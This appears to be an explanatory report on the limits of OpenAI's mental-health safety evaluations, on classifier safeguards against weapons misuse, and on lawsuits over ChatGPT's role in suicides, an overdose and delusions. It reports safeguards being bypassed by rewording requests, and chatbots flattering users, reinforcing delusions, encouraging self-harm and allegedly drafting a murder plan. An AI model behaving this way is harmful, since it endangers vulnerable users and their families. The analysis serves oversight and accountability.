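OpenAI claims over 95% reliability in long conversations, but its chart describes the test as requests for self-harm or suicide instructions. The figure therefore measures whether the chatbot withholds dangerous content, not whether it notices that someone is getting worse. OpenAI didn't explain whether a failure meant one bad reply or one bad conversation. If 95% of replies were safe and failures were independent, only about 36% of 20-reply conversations would be free of failures, a far worse result than if 95% of whole conversations were safe.

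### Why a hard test set doesn't give a failure rate

OpenAI chose the test conversations behind its automated scores because they were likely to produce bad replies, so the 91% score is not the share of real suicidal conversations that ChatGPT handles properly. OpenAI says elsewhere that such tests are closer to a "worst case" and typically use very long conversations in which earlier models have already responded badly. Ordinary conversations should go wrong less often.

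Choosing hard cases also affects comparisons between models. Two hypothetical models might each fail in 10% of conversations, with unrelated failures. On a test built entirely from the first model's failures, the first would score 0% and the second about 90%, though neither is safer overall. Real models from one company tend to share weaknesses, which makes the distortion smaller. Still, OpenAI built its tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so part of the rise from 27% to 92% may come from that choice.

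OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a later test in which GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 48% of a set of attacks seeking help with severe violence, while GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model released in September 2026, resisted 98%. OpenAI similarly warns that low scores for the older models were expected, because other models had generated the prompts specifically to defeat earlier versions of GPT. Half the attacks came from a model that OpenAI had not used to create Astra's training data, which is some evidence that Astra learned to do more than recognise familiar attacks.

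The estimates from ChatGPT's real traffic avoid some of these problems. In October 2025 OpenAI said the updates had reduced the rate of replies about suicide and self-harm that fell short of its standards by about 65%. But it did not give the starting rate. A 65% reduction could be a fall from 20% to 7%, which would leave roughly one in fourteen replies below standard, or a fall from 1% to 0.35%.

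The same difficulty affects the gains OpenAI reported for its May 2026 updates. OpenAI said safe replies improved by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in ones about harming others. When the danger was spread across separate chats with GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, the improvements were 39% and 52% respectively. A 50% improvement could mean that the share of safe replies rose from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The safety summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, and a factual mistake could make a later chat needlessly cautious or hide a real danger.

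### The same measures in 2026

Before releasing GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI started using tests in which a simulated user reacts to the model's messages. These tests resemble a real conversation more than a fixed transcript does, and the score is the share of the model's messages that don't violate policy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for models released on 6 August, compares the new default models with the one they replaced.

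| Subject of simulated conversation | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.6 Luna (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 99.1% | 98.1% | 97.7% |
| Emotional reliance | 98.9% | 96.1% | 96.5% |
| Self-harm | 96.7% | 90.1% | 91.1% |

In the self-harm conversations, the share of unsafe messages rose from 3.3% to 9.9% when Sol replaced the older model. OpenAI acknowledged a statistically significant decline in safety but released the model. It said it had seen no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the model with real users, and that it would look into the discrepancy.

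Both results could be right, because the simulated users were adversarial and most real users aren't. A trial with real users may also contain too few dangerous conversations to reveal a change. OpenAI gave no figures from the trial, so readers can't judge how large an increase it would have detected. The drop may matter most for people who talk for a long time. If failures were independent, which they probably aren't, the chance that a 20-message conversation contained no unsafe message would fall from 51% at the old rate to 12% at the new one.

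The release also makes the results of outside tests of ChatGPT for Teens harder to interpret. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's models 12 days before the teenage version launched, in the middle of the Youth AI Safety Institute's first round of testing, so the institute's "before" figures probably mix replies from different models.

The August card was the first to include separate tests for users under 18. On self-harm, Sol avoided disallowed content in 98.7% of difficult cases, compared with 97.7% for the previous model. The institute's finding that ChatGPT missed more than a quarter of warranted crisis referrals is compatible with these figures because it concerned help missing from the replies, not disallowed content.

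Sol did less well on eating disorders. It scored 80.8%, up from 63.5%, so nearly one reply in five still broke the teenage rules on this hard test set. OpenAI said none of the differences on the teenage tests was statistically significant. If the cases were independent, a 17-point difference would normally be significant unless each model was tested on fewer than about 50 of them. If the test was that small, the gain and the remaining failure rate are both rough estimates.

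In September OpenAI reported that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all three kinds of simulated conversation and all six categories concerning teenagers, with some of the largest gains on eating disorders. Two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, followed on 22 September. Their results in the simulated conversations did not differ significantly from those of the GPT-5.6 models, so the protection users get may depend on which model they are using.

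How well safeguards work may also depend on whether the user types or speaks. In OpenAI's test of its voice models, GPT-Live-1 scored 96% on self-harm, up from 89% for the older voice system, but 82% on emotional reliance, down from 88%.

OpenAI runs most of these tests without the classifiers and other protections used in ChatGPT, so the complete product may block some of the unsafe replies that lower a model's score. But tests run this way can't detect a router that fails to transfer a conversation or an alert that never arrives.

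The closest estimate of a real-world failure rate comes from a method OpenAI calls deployment simulation. For its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), the company sampled past ChatGPT conversations from users who let it use their data. It removed the last reply from each, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new one and used automated labels to find violations. OpenAI predicted that disallowed mental-health replies would fall from 0.03% to 0.02% of turns. To check the method, it simulated an older model and compared the predictions with that model's actual results. The predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.2.

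The 0.02% violation rate is measured across all conversation turns, including requests for recipes and computer code. If one turn in a thousand involved a mental-health problem, 0.02% of all turns would equal a fifth of the sensitive ones. OpenAI would need to publish the number of sensitive turns for readers to calculate the rate that matters to someone in distress. The simulation also replaces only the last reply, so it can't show how the conversation would have gone with the new model from the start.

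### Stronger protection against weapons misuse

Companies have worked harder to prevent their models from helping people make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are a well-tested example. Anthropic writes a list of permitted and forbidden subjects, uses a language model to generate many examples of each, and trains classifiers on them. One classifier checks the user's message, and another checks the answer as the model writes it, so the system can stop an answer partway through.

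In early 2025 Anthropic reported testing its safety classifiers against 10,000 computer-generated attack prompts. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. The classifiers increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. An earlier version had resisted thousands of hours of attacks by human testers, but it refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run.

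In January 2026, Anthropic described a design that needs less computing power. A simple detector monitors the model's internal activity during every exchange and passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. Anthropic reported that this required about 1% more computing and had a refusal rate of 0.05% on ordinary traffic. OpenAI introduced similar detectors with two of the GPT-5.6 models, and says its protections for Sol blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful hacking activity than those for earlier models. It acknowledges that these protections can interfere with legitimate use, and users can retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

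Tests of OpenAI's biology safeguards by SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, show the trade-off more directly. SecureBio sent requests that a safe system should refuse and others that it should answer. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also blocked 4.7% of the harmless ones, up from 1%. The 4.7% can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 0.05%, because SecureBio's harmless requests were about biology and Anthropic's figure covers ordinary traffic of every kind.

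The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, has found that experts can still bypass the strongest safeguards it has examined, though this now takes much more skill and time.

### Would this suit conversations about distress?

A strong output classifier could help with one part of the problem, withholding suicide methods and other dangerous details. The rule against giving these details applies to everybody, so the classifier doesn't have to guess who is asking. Because it checks each answer separately, it could also catch harmful answers that a model gives after its safeguards have weakened over a long conversation. There is a strong case for using the kind of protection that companies built for weapons on this narrow task, especially now that it requires much less computing power.

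The kind of classifier used to block weapons questions would be much less suitable for recognising distress. Weapons classifiers detect a fairly small body of technical knowledge that few people need. Signs of distress include missed meals, a lost job or a sudden calm, and their meaning depends on the person and the rest of the conversation. Blocking a question about a dangerous virus inconveniences a researcher, who may be able to apply for special access, such as through OpenAI's programme for biologists, but nobody could sensibly ask a grieving person to prove a legitimate purpose.

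False alarms would also be a larger problem for a distress classifier. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts, or 500 in a million. Suppose a classifier caught all 500. If it wrongly flagged other messages at the 0.38% rate of Anthropic's earlier system, it would add about 3,800 false alarms, and only about 12% of its flags would be correct. At the newer system's 0.05% rate, about half would be correct. A real distress classifier would probably do worse than either, because the signals are so ambiguous.

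The right response to a flag also depends on the danger. Stopping the answer is usually enough for a weapons request, but when a person is in danger, the system has to keep talking and respond well. Astra may offer a compromise. OpenAI tested it on ambiguous conversations with and without notes on earlier warning signs. The notes let the model take more care without ending the conversation. OpenAI reports significant gains on these tests. It also says Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than its predecessors, so the gains are less likely to have come from refusing more requests overall.

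### What "no system is perfect" leaves out

OpenAI says in its description of Trusted Contact that "no system is perfect" and that a notification may not reflect exactly what someone is going through.

The statement is true, and in it OpenAI concedes that an alert may misdescribe the user's situation. OpenAI doesn't mention the opposite error, failing to send an alert when someone is in danger, which is far more serious for the family. Human reviewers can stop a mistaken alert, but they never see the cases that the automated system fails to flag. OpenAI's aim of finishing each review within an hour has the same limitation, because the hour starts only after the system flags a case. OpenAI hasn't said what share of reviews meet the target or how many serious cases the system misses.

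The company is more specific about deliberate attacks. In its card for Astra, it says there are likely to be methods of bypassing the safeguards of any model of this type on many different requests. Its stated goal is to make attackers spend "considerable time and effort" finding them. Outsiders can test whether it meets that goal by measuring how long skilled people take.

OpenAI has no comparable public standard for distress. It could, for example, commit to a maximum share of high-risk conversations in which ChatGPT fails to offer help, and let clinicians outside the company check a sample. It could also say how large a decline in self-harm test scores would stop a release. In its August decision, OpenAI disclosed a measured decline and judged it acceptable without saying what result would have been unacceptable.

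## What private lawsuits claim was missing

Families and injured users are asking California's courts to decide what protection OpenAI owed them. Many of their complaints describe a chatbot that agreed with the user, kept the conversation going or volunteered the harmful content, rather than a user who got around a refusal. Much of the dispute therefore concerns safeguards that were missing or did nothing.

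### Twelve cases before one judge

In November 2025, seven plaintiffs petitioned California's courts to group their lawsuits against OpenAI with an earlier one by the parents of Adam Raine, for a total of eight cases.

| Person harmed | Age | Harm alleged | County of filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine | 16 | Death by suicide | San Francisco |
| Amaurie Lacey | 17 | Death by suicide | San Francisco |
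| Zane Shamblin | 23 | Death by suicide | Los Angeles |
| Joshua Enneking | 26 | Death by suicide | San Francisco |
| Joseph Ceccanti | 48 | Death by suicide | Los Angeles |
| Jacob Irwin | 30 | Delusions and suicidal thoughts | San Francisco |
| Hannah Madden | 32 | Delusions and suicidal thoughts | Los Angeles |
| Allan Brooks | 48 | Delusions | Los Angeles |

(The petition also gives Enneking's age as 32 in one place, but Tech Justice Law, a litigation group that represents his family, gives it as 26.)

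Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request on 3 February 2026, in San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), and included four later cases: *DeCruise*, *Jacquez*, *Gray* and *First County Bank*, which concerns the Soelberg killing. The twelve cases became the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, or JCCP 5431.

Coordination lets one judge manage the documents, witnesses and legal questions that the cases share, though each case can still have its own trial. The petitioners expected to question at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses. They argued that all eight cases involved the same model, GPT-4o, and harms that arose in or after April 2025. OpenAI supported coordination without conceding anything about the claims, while the Raines and First County Bank opposed it. Judge Murphy also paused all twelve cases until a coordination judge took over, which delayed further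 argument about whether the complaints were legally sufficient.

More cases are likely to join. Tech Justice Law and its partner firms filed four complaints on 14 October 2026, adding to the dozen they had already filed, according to Bernard and Hendrix.

The petition alleges that OpenAI released ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing and designed it to make users psychologically dependent. It cites a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms, flattery, prompts that keep the exchange going, and round-the-clock availability. Most of these are design features rather than missing safeguards, but a product that encourages people to keep talking may undermine a rule that tells it to stop. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, cautions that such a motion is a "partisan presentation".

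The petition's summaries of the Shamblin, Lacey, Enneking and Ceccanti cases don't mention the chatbot refusing a request or the user getting around a refusal. They attribute all four deaths to the chatbot's design. Such details have little relevance to a petition about coordination, so their absence doesn't prove that no bypass occurred.

### Four kinds of insufficiency

When plaintiffs call ChatGPT's safeguards inadequate, they can mean four different things, each of which needs different evidence.

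Some plaintiffs say that OpenAI lacked a safeguard, or that it had one and loosened it. Zane Shamblin's parents allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to stay engaged with suicidal users when it should have refused or disengaged, according to a summary by the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). By their account, their son had no refusal to get around. Loosening is easier to prove in one respect, because OpenAI's earlier use of a safeguard is strong evidence that the safeguard was possible. A plaintiff who says that a safeguard never existed needs other evidence of that.

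Others say that a safeguard failed too easily. In these cases, the chatbot first refuses or points to a helpline, then complies when the user rewords the request, claims an innocent purpose or keeps asking. *Raine* includes this claim. Of the four accusations, only this one requires a bypass. A transcript can prove that the safeguard failed once, but showing that it was generally weak requires repeated tests of the same version of the chatbot. OpenAI has removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so the plaintiffs may need the company's own test records or access to the old model.

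A third accusation is that OpenAI detected danger but failed to respond adequately. A woman suing as Jane Doe says ChatGPT reinforced the delusions of a user who was stalking her. OpenAI deactivated his account in August 2025 after an automated safety flag but restored it after a human review, according to the complaint described in eWEEK's *OpenAI Sued Over Claims ChatGPT Fueled Stalking Delusions*. Doe submitted an abuse report that November. She says OpenAI called it "extremely serious and troubling" but did not act on it, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. Police arrested the man in January on four felony counts, including communicating bomb threats.

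If OpenAI's records confirm this account, Doe won't have to prove that a better detector was possible, because the existing one worked. But a reviewer's mistake about one user wouldn't show that the product's design was defective. Her complaint, Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), instead begins with negligent entrustment, the claim that a defendant let someone use a dangerous thing despite reason to know that person was likely to misuse it. Another complaint, Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), includes negligent undertaking, the claim that a defendant took on a protective task and did it carelessly. That theory could become more important as OpenAI promises more alerts and human reviews.

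Shamblin's parents allege that ChatGPT displayed a message about handing the conversation to a human, but no human took over and the chatbot kept responding. If so, the message was worse than having no safeguard, because it could have led him to expect help that wasn't coming.

The petition's remaining accusation is that OpenAI failed to warn users, or the parents of minors, about known dangers in the foreseeable use of ChatGPT. A plaintiff can win on a failure-to-warn claim even if the design was acceptable, but has to show that a proper warning would have made a difference. For example, a parent who learned that safeguards could weaken in long conversations might have forbidden late-night use. A general notice that ChatGPT makes mistakes would not have covered that risk.

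### The plaintiffs' argument and the evidence for it

Most of these accusations rest on the argument that OpenAI could foresee the danger, that a safer design was feasible, and that the company's choice of a different design caused the harm.

To show that the danger was foreseeable, plaintiffs need evidence of what OpenAI knew before each person was harmed. The seven lawsuits filed in November 2025 allege that the company released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that the model was dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative, Fortune (2025) reports. Emails and test results could show whether those warnings existed and how specific they were. OpenAI could reply that warnings about flattery didn't alert it to a risk of death.

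OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, the same month that the harms described in the petition begin. It acknowledged in August that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, and in October it estimated how many users showed signs of suicidal planning. The August and October disclosures are weak evidence of what OpenAI knew that spring, but they would make it very hard to argue that a similar death in 2026 was unforeseeable.

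To show that a safeguard was feasible, plaintiffs need to identify a specific alternative that would have worked at the time. The Raines argued in their original complaint that OpenAI could identify and stop dangerous conversations because it already blocked requests for copyrighted material, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. The comparison shows that OpenAI could interrupt a reply, but not that it could recognise despair in an ordinary conversation, which is much harder than recognising a protected song. Anthropic's classifiers for weapons questions are a closer precedent, though only for blocking dangerous instructions.

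OpenAI's later improvements may also help plaintiffs prove feasibility. California generally bars plaintiffs from using a repair made after an injury to prove negligence, partly to avoid discouraging repairs. But the state's supreme court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that this rule doesn't apply to strict product liability, which doesn't require proof of negligence. A jury might therefore hear about Trusted Contact or parental alerts when deciding whether the earlier design was defective, with an instruction not to treat them as an admission of negligence.

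To support the claim that OpenAI chose otherwise, plaintiffs need records of the alternatives it considered and why it rejected them. Tech Justice Law, describing *Lacey*, says the company rushed GPT-4o to market and bypassed meaningful safety testing. A shortened test schedule would support this, especially if employees had objected. OpenAI could answer that every release involves a compromise between risk, usefulness and over-refusal, and that choosing a design with a known risk is not the same as choosing the harm. The reason for the choice matters most if the plaintiffs seek punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish the defendant and deter others. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) notes that courts have awarded them when a company knew of a danger and failed to warn, or intentionally sold a defectively designed product.

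Causation is probably the hardest thing for plaintiffs to prove in the suicide cases. In California, the defendant's conduct must have been a substantial factor in the harm. It doesn't have to be the only cause, but it usually isn't a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened anyway. OpenAI can point to earlier illness, other pressures and the person's own decision. The plaintiffs can use the chat transcript to show what changed after the person started talking to ChatGPT, and testimony from family and doctors to rule out other explanations.

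Statistics would help only if the effect were large. Suppose a design feature multiplies the risk of suicide among a certain group of users by R. The share of deaths in that group that would not have occurred without the feature is

(R − 1) / R.

If the relative risk, R, is 1.5, the exposure accounts for one-third of the cases among exposed people. It accounts for more than half only when R is greater than 2. A civil plaintiff has to show that causation is more likely than not, so a study that found a 50% increase in risk would not be enough without evidence about the particular person. Experiments with simulated users can't be used to estimate R, because they measure what chatbots write, not what happens to people afterwards.

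### Two tests for a design defect, and how negligence differs

In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), California's supreme court set out two ways a plaintiff can prove a design defect. Both apply to ChatGPT only if the law treats it as a product.

Under the consumer expectations test, a product's design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when it is used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. A parent could argue that nobody expects a homework assistant to encourage a child to die. The test appeals to plaintiffs because they can make this argument with little technical evidence.

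But in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the court limited the test to cases in which users know from everyday experience how safe the product should be. OpenAI could argue that ordinary people have no settled expectation of how a language model will behave after thousands of messages. The plaintiffs have a better answer when the alleged failure is simple, such as giving dangerous instructions to someone who has just threatened suicide. Ordinary users' expectations are harder to identify when a chatbot gradually reinforces an unusual belief.

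Under the risk-benefit test, jurors weigh the dangers of the design against its advantages. They can consider how serious and likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, how much it would have cost and what drawbacks it would have had. Once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the defendant has to prove that the benefits outweighed the risks. This shift in the burden of proof could matter a great deal in the ChatGPT cases, because OpenAI holds most of the data on how often its safeguards fail and how many harmless conversations a stricter setting would interrupt.

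Law professor Robin Feldman, discussing a case over ChatGPT's legal advice, told the Daily Journal that the court will weigh an alleged defect against how a potential fix would affect the product. A blanket ban on discussing suicide would fare badly under that test because it would cut off people seeking support, while a filter that withheld methods from everyone would be much easier to defend.

A negligence claim depends on whether the company took reasonable care, given what it knew or should have known at the time. Under the risk-benefit test, jurors can judge the design with hindsight, so a product can fail even if its makers were careful. The complaint in *Kristie Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation* (Tech Justice Law, 2026) combines the two approaches by pleading both design defect and failure to warn twice, once as strict liability and once as negligence.

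The Shamblin, Lacey, Enneking and Ceccanti cases also plead negligence per se, which lets a court presume negligence from the violation of a law meant to prevent that kind of harm. All four rely on California's ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, and *Shamblin* adds manslaughter. Tech Justice Law's *Shamblin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* describes Shamblin's parents as the first plaintiffs to allege that OpenAI and its chief executive committed manslaughter by deploying a product. The word "deliberately" in the suicide law is a serious obstacle because transcripts can show what the chatbot wrote, but the plaintiffs must also connect those words to the intentions of a person or company.

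### The overdose case

*Turner-Scott*, filed in May 2026, concerns loosened safeguards. Sam Nelson, 19, died of an accidental overdose on 31 May 2025 after months of asking ChatGPT about drugs. His parents, Leila Turner-Scott and Angus Scott, say the chatbot recommended a fatal combination of substances and didn't recognise that he was dying. According to Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, ChatGPT gave some of the advice unprompted.

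Gizmodo reports that, according to the complaint, ChatGPT warned Nelson shortly before his death that mixing certain drugs could be dangerous, but kept giving him advice and never told him to seek urgent medical attention. A bypass can't explain that last omission, because even if he had persuaded the chatbot to discuss drugs, it should still have told him to get help when his symptoms became alarming.

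His parents allege that OpenAI knowingly weakened guardrails in newer versions to increase engagement, according to the Daily Journal. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuit as Texas Couple Alleges ChatGPT Role* reports that his mother told CBS News the company "took away the programming" that made the chatbot stop such conversations. Comparing replies from several versions could show whether ChatGPT became more willing to answer, but not whether anyone intended this, because a model's behaviour can change unexpectedly during training. OpenAI's written policies, instructions to the model and release discussions would be better evidence of intent.

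There is also a good reason to give some drug information to people who will use drugs anyway. A warning about a dangerous combination may save someone who would turn to a worse source if the chatbot simply refused. That would reasonably justify a reply that only gave the warning, but not one that recommended the combination.

In a statement reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*, OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said the conversations took place on a version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. It added that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical or mental health care and that the company had continued to strengthen responses in sensitive situations.

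The withdrawal of the old version is relevant to whether a court needs to order changes now, but it is no defence to a claim for damages, which depends on the product Nelson used. The statement about medical care might help OpenAI against the warning claim if Nelson saw something similar at the time, but a general disclaimer may carry little weight beside specific, confident advice. The parents also accuse OpenAI of practising medicine without authorisation, according to Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*.

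### The death of Mathias Habib

Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, mostly used ChatGPT for homework and hobbies before he started asking it about Stoicism in January 2026. He first asked whether the philosophy was a cult, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). His parents allege that over the next three months the chatbot steered him towards nihilism and reinforced troubling ideas about life and death. They say that at about 2:10 a.m. on 30 March, he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life. He died by suicide 23 days later.

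Neither LBCI nor the family's lawyers describe the boy getting around a refusal. Tech Justice Law (2026) says the chatbot led him into these conversations "unprompted". His opening question doesn't contradict this, because he asked about a philosophy, not for an argument that death is freedom. The full transcript should show how much he and the chatbot each steered the conversations. Messages from months of conversation can be quoted selectively, so both sides will need to present more than the worst ones.

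The family also claims that ChatGPT detected danger, or should have, and alerted nobody. His mother said ChatGPT had 23 days to warn her. OpenAI had offered parental alerts since September 2025, but only for linked accounts, and LBCI doesn't say whether the family had linked theirs. If they had, the court would need to find out whether the detector missed the 30 March message or a reviewer decided against an alert. If they hadn't, the parents would have to argue that OpenAI should have required a link for a 15-year-old or found another way to reach an adult.

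This case differs from the first twelve in two ways. By 2026, OpenAI had publicly acknowledged many of the relevant risks, which makes foreseeability easier to prove. It had also removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February, so the conversation on 30 March was probably with a newer model. The plaintiffs would then need evidence about that model, and the case would fit less well into a proceeding that began with claims about GPT-4o.

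According to the family, a police investigation found no history of mental illness or family conflict and identified prolonged exposure to AI-generated philosophical discussions as a contributing factor. That finding supports causation, but a court would still want to know how investigators reached it and from what evidence. The lawyers' announcement and LBCI's report include no reply from OpenAI.

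### The alleged murder plan

According to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, a lawsuit reported in November 2026 alleges that ChatGPT fuelled a North Carolina woman's delusions that her husband was abusive and would leave her with nothing in a divorce. It then allegedly produced a "personalized plan" to help her murder him and avoid punishment.

Law360's summary mentions no refusal, no bypass and no response from OpenAI. OpenAI's rules forbid detailed, actionable instructions for hurting people regardless of the user's reason, so the alleged plan would violate them even if she had reworded her request. Breaking an internal rule isn't automatically negligence, but it would make it harder for OpenAI to argue that the reply was an acceptable compromise.

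The earlier messages were harder to answer safely. Someone who says her husband is abusive may be telling the truth and need urgent help, and a chatbot that dismissed her account as delusional could endanger her. It could offer support without confirming claims it cannot check. Once she asked for help killing him, it was much clearer what a safe reply required. If the system flagged the conversation, the plaintiffs could also ask whether anyone reviewed it under OpenAI's process for threats to other people.

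### What the plaintiffs want changed

Private plaintiffs generally ask for money and for court orders that would change the product. Such orders would also affect users outside the lawsuit, so courts have to consider the burden on them as well as whether the change might have prevented the alleged harm.

One proposed order would make ChatGPT end conversations about self-harm. This would prevent safeguards from gradually weakening and stop the chatbot from continuing to encourage someone in danger. But people in distress have described refusals as shaming or as another rejection, and once the conversation ends, the chatbot can't ask about immediate safety. The order would also cut off people discussing their recovery or a relative's death. A narrower order could require OpenAI to block self-harm methods and encouragement while still allowing supportive conversation. It would be harder to enforce,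 because someone would have to decide whether a reply was supportive enough.

Plaintiffs also want OpenAI to alert an emergency contact when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. OpenAI already offers something similar through Trusted Contact and parental alerts, but adults must opt in and parents must link an account. A compulsory system would reach people who never set one up. It could also expose what a user said in private to an abusive partner or parent, and some users would stop disclosing suicidal thoughts if they knew someone would be told. The case for compulsory alerts is stronger for a 15-year-old than for an adult, but the alert should be able to go to someone other than a parent, since a parent may be causing the danger.

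Some requests concern only one user. *Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026), filed in April, asks for an emergency order to block the man's access to ChatGPT and make OpenAI check that he has not opened new accounts. OpenAI agreed to suspend his account but refused the rest, according to Doe's lawyers. An order about one person with a documented history would create far fewer false alarms than a rule for every user. But it would be hard to enforce because a banned user can sign up with different details, and stricter identity checks would reduce everyone else's privacy.

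The Habibs want children's access to ChatGPT restricted until an independent party has verified that it is safe for them. OpenAI would have to prove its safety before another child used it. The restrictions would also require a reliable way to identify children, and could push some of them towards chatbots with weaker protections. The court or an outside body would have to define "safe" precisely and set a standard a company could meet, since requiring that no child ever receive a harmful reply would amount to a permanent ban.

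In *Turner-Scott*, the parents want a court to halt ChatGPT Health, which lets users connect medical records and wellness apps, until scientific tests and independent oversight show that it is safe. OpenAI launched the service in 2026, after their son had died. The parents argue that a company whose general chatbot gave lethal advice should not expand into health without proof of safety. But a halt would not stop people from asking the general chatbot the same questions, and it might take away records that could make answers safer. Testing both products on dangerous drug questions would address the alleged failure more directly.

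Clearer warnings would be cheaper and interfere less with legitimate use. Companies could warn parents about the limits of alerts and warn users that long conversations may be less safe. But people often ignore repeated notices, especially when they are intoxicated, delusional or thinking about suicide. A warning to a parent before the child starts using ChatGPT is therefore more likely to help than one the child sees during a crisis.

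## Whether getting around a safeguard is misuse by the user or a defect in the product

OpenAI gave its best-known answer to such accusations in *Raine v. OpenAI*, the oldest of the coordinated cases. The company denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death, and argues that if the chatbot did play a part, it was because he misused it. His parents reply that he used ChatGPT as OpenAI had built it to be used. The same dispute could come up in any case involving a bypass.

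### The case so far

Adam Raine was a high school student in California. According to Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, filed for his parents, he began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for help with geometry, chemistry and Spanish. Late that autumn he told it he felt lonely and empty, and he later said he was thinking about suicide. His parents allege that by January 2025 the chatbot was giving him information about methods, and that his use rose from under an hour a day in December to nearly four hours by March. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025, aged 16.

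The Raines allege that ChatGPT did more than give their son information. They say it presented itself as the only one who really understood him and offered to help him write a farewell note. When he wrote that he wanted his family to find a sign of his plans and stop him, ChatGPT allegedly urged him to keep the sign hidden. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that need more context.

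Matthew and Maria Raine's *Complaint* (2025), filed on 26 August, makes seven claims against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Four allege defective design and failure to warn, with one strict liability claim and one negligence claim for each. The other three are a claim under California's unfair competition law, a wrongful death claim for the family's own loss, and a survival action for claims Adam could have brought himself had he lived. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that the parents also want changes to ChatGPT, including mandatory age verification.

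In October 2025 they amended the complaint to allege that OpenAI had loosened its rules on self-harm conversations before Adam's death. Their lawyers say this changes the theory of the case from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could raise the damages (Ostrovsky, TIME, 2025).

OpenAI filed its answer, the formal response to the lawsuit's allegations, on 25 November. Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide* lists a general denial and defences that include lack of causation, comparative fault, misuse and Section 230, the US statute that shields online services from liability for content supplied by others. OpenAI also gave the court the chat transcripts under seal. In December it said the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed and that it would follow the court's decision on what to release.

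The coordination order of February 2026 paused *Raine*. Swift (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that on 24 July a judge began planning how to manage litigation that could last for years. The plaintiffs' lawyers expected the number of lawsuits to grow from about two dozen to at least 50. Swift mentions no trial date for *Raine* and no ruling on the misuse defence.

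### Whether OpenAI loosened its rules

The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, says OpenAI is blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". To support this, the amended complaint compares three versions of OpenAI's written rules.

| Date | What the rules told ChatGPT to do about self-harm |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts it |
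| May 2024 | Let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support, offer crisis resources, and not change or quit the conversation |
| February 2025 | Not encourage or enable it, try to prevent imminent harm, offer support, and never change or quit the conversation |

The February 2025 version also moved self-harm from the list of disallowed content, which still included copyrighted material, to a section about taking extra care.

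The family describes the 2022 rule as a ban on any discussion of suicide. The wording they quote is narrower, because a teenager who confesses to suicidal thoughts isn't asking for content that promotes them. OpenAI also says it has trained its models since early 2023 to respond to such users with supportive language, which is hard to reconcile with a policy of flat refusal until May 2024. Many people in distress have found flat refusals hurtful, so replacing them with supportive replies could be reasonable.

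The instruction never to quit the conversation is harder to defend. It makes sense for someone who needs company until help arrives, but much less for someone using the conversation to plan. OpenAI could reply that a chatbot can keep talking and still withhold dangerous details, as the company's rules required.

The Raines point out that Adam's use soared after the February change. But his distress was growing over the same weeks, and a new version of a public document doesn't prove that the model changed on that date. As in *Turner-Scott*, comparing replies from the model versions before and after the change would help.

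If the replies in the complaint are accurate, many of them broke OpenAI's rules at the time. This helps the family argue that the product was defective but makes it harder to argue that OpenAI intended those replies. The word "programmed" is also a little misleading. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, who says nobody specifically programs what a generative AI system does. For a strict liability claim, it may be enough that OpenAI's training produced a dangerous product. To prove intentional misconduct, the family would need evidence that OpenAI chose this behaviour, or knew about it and released the model anyway.

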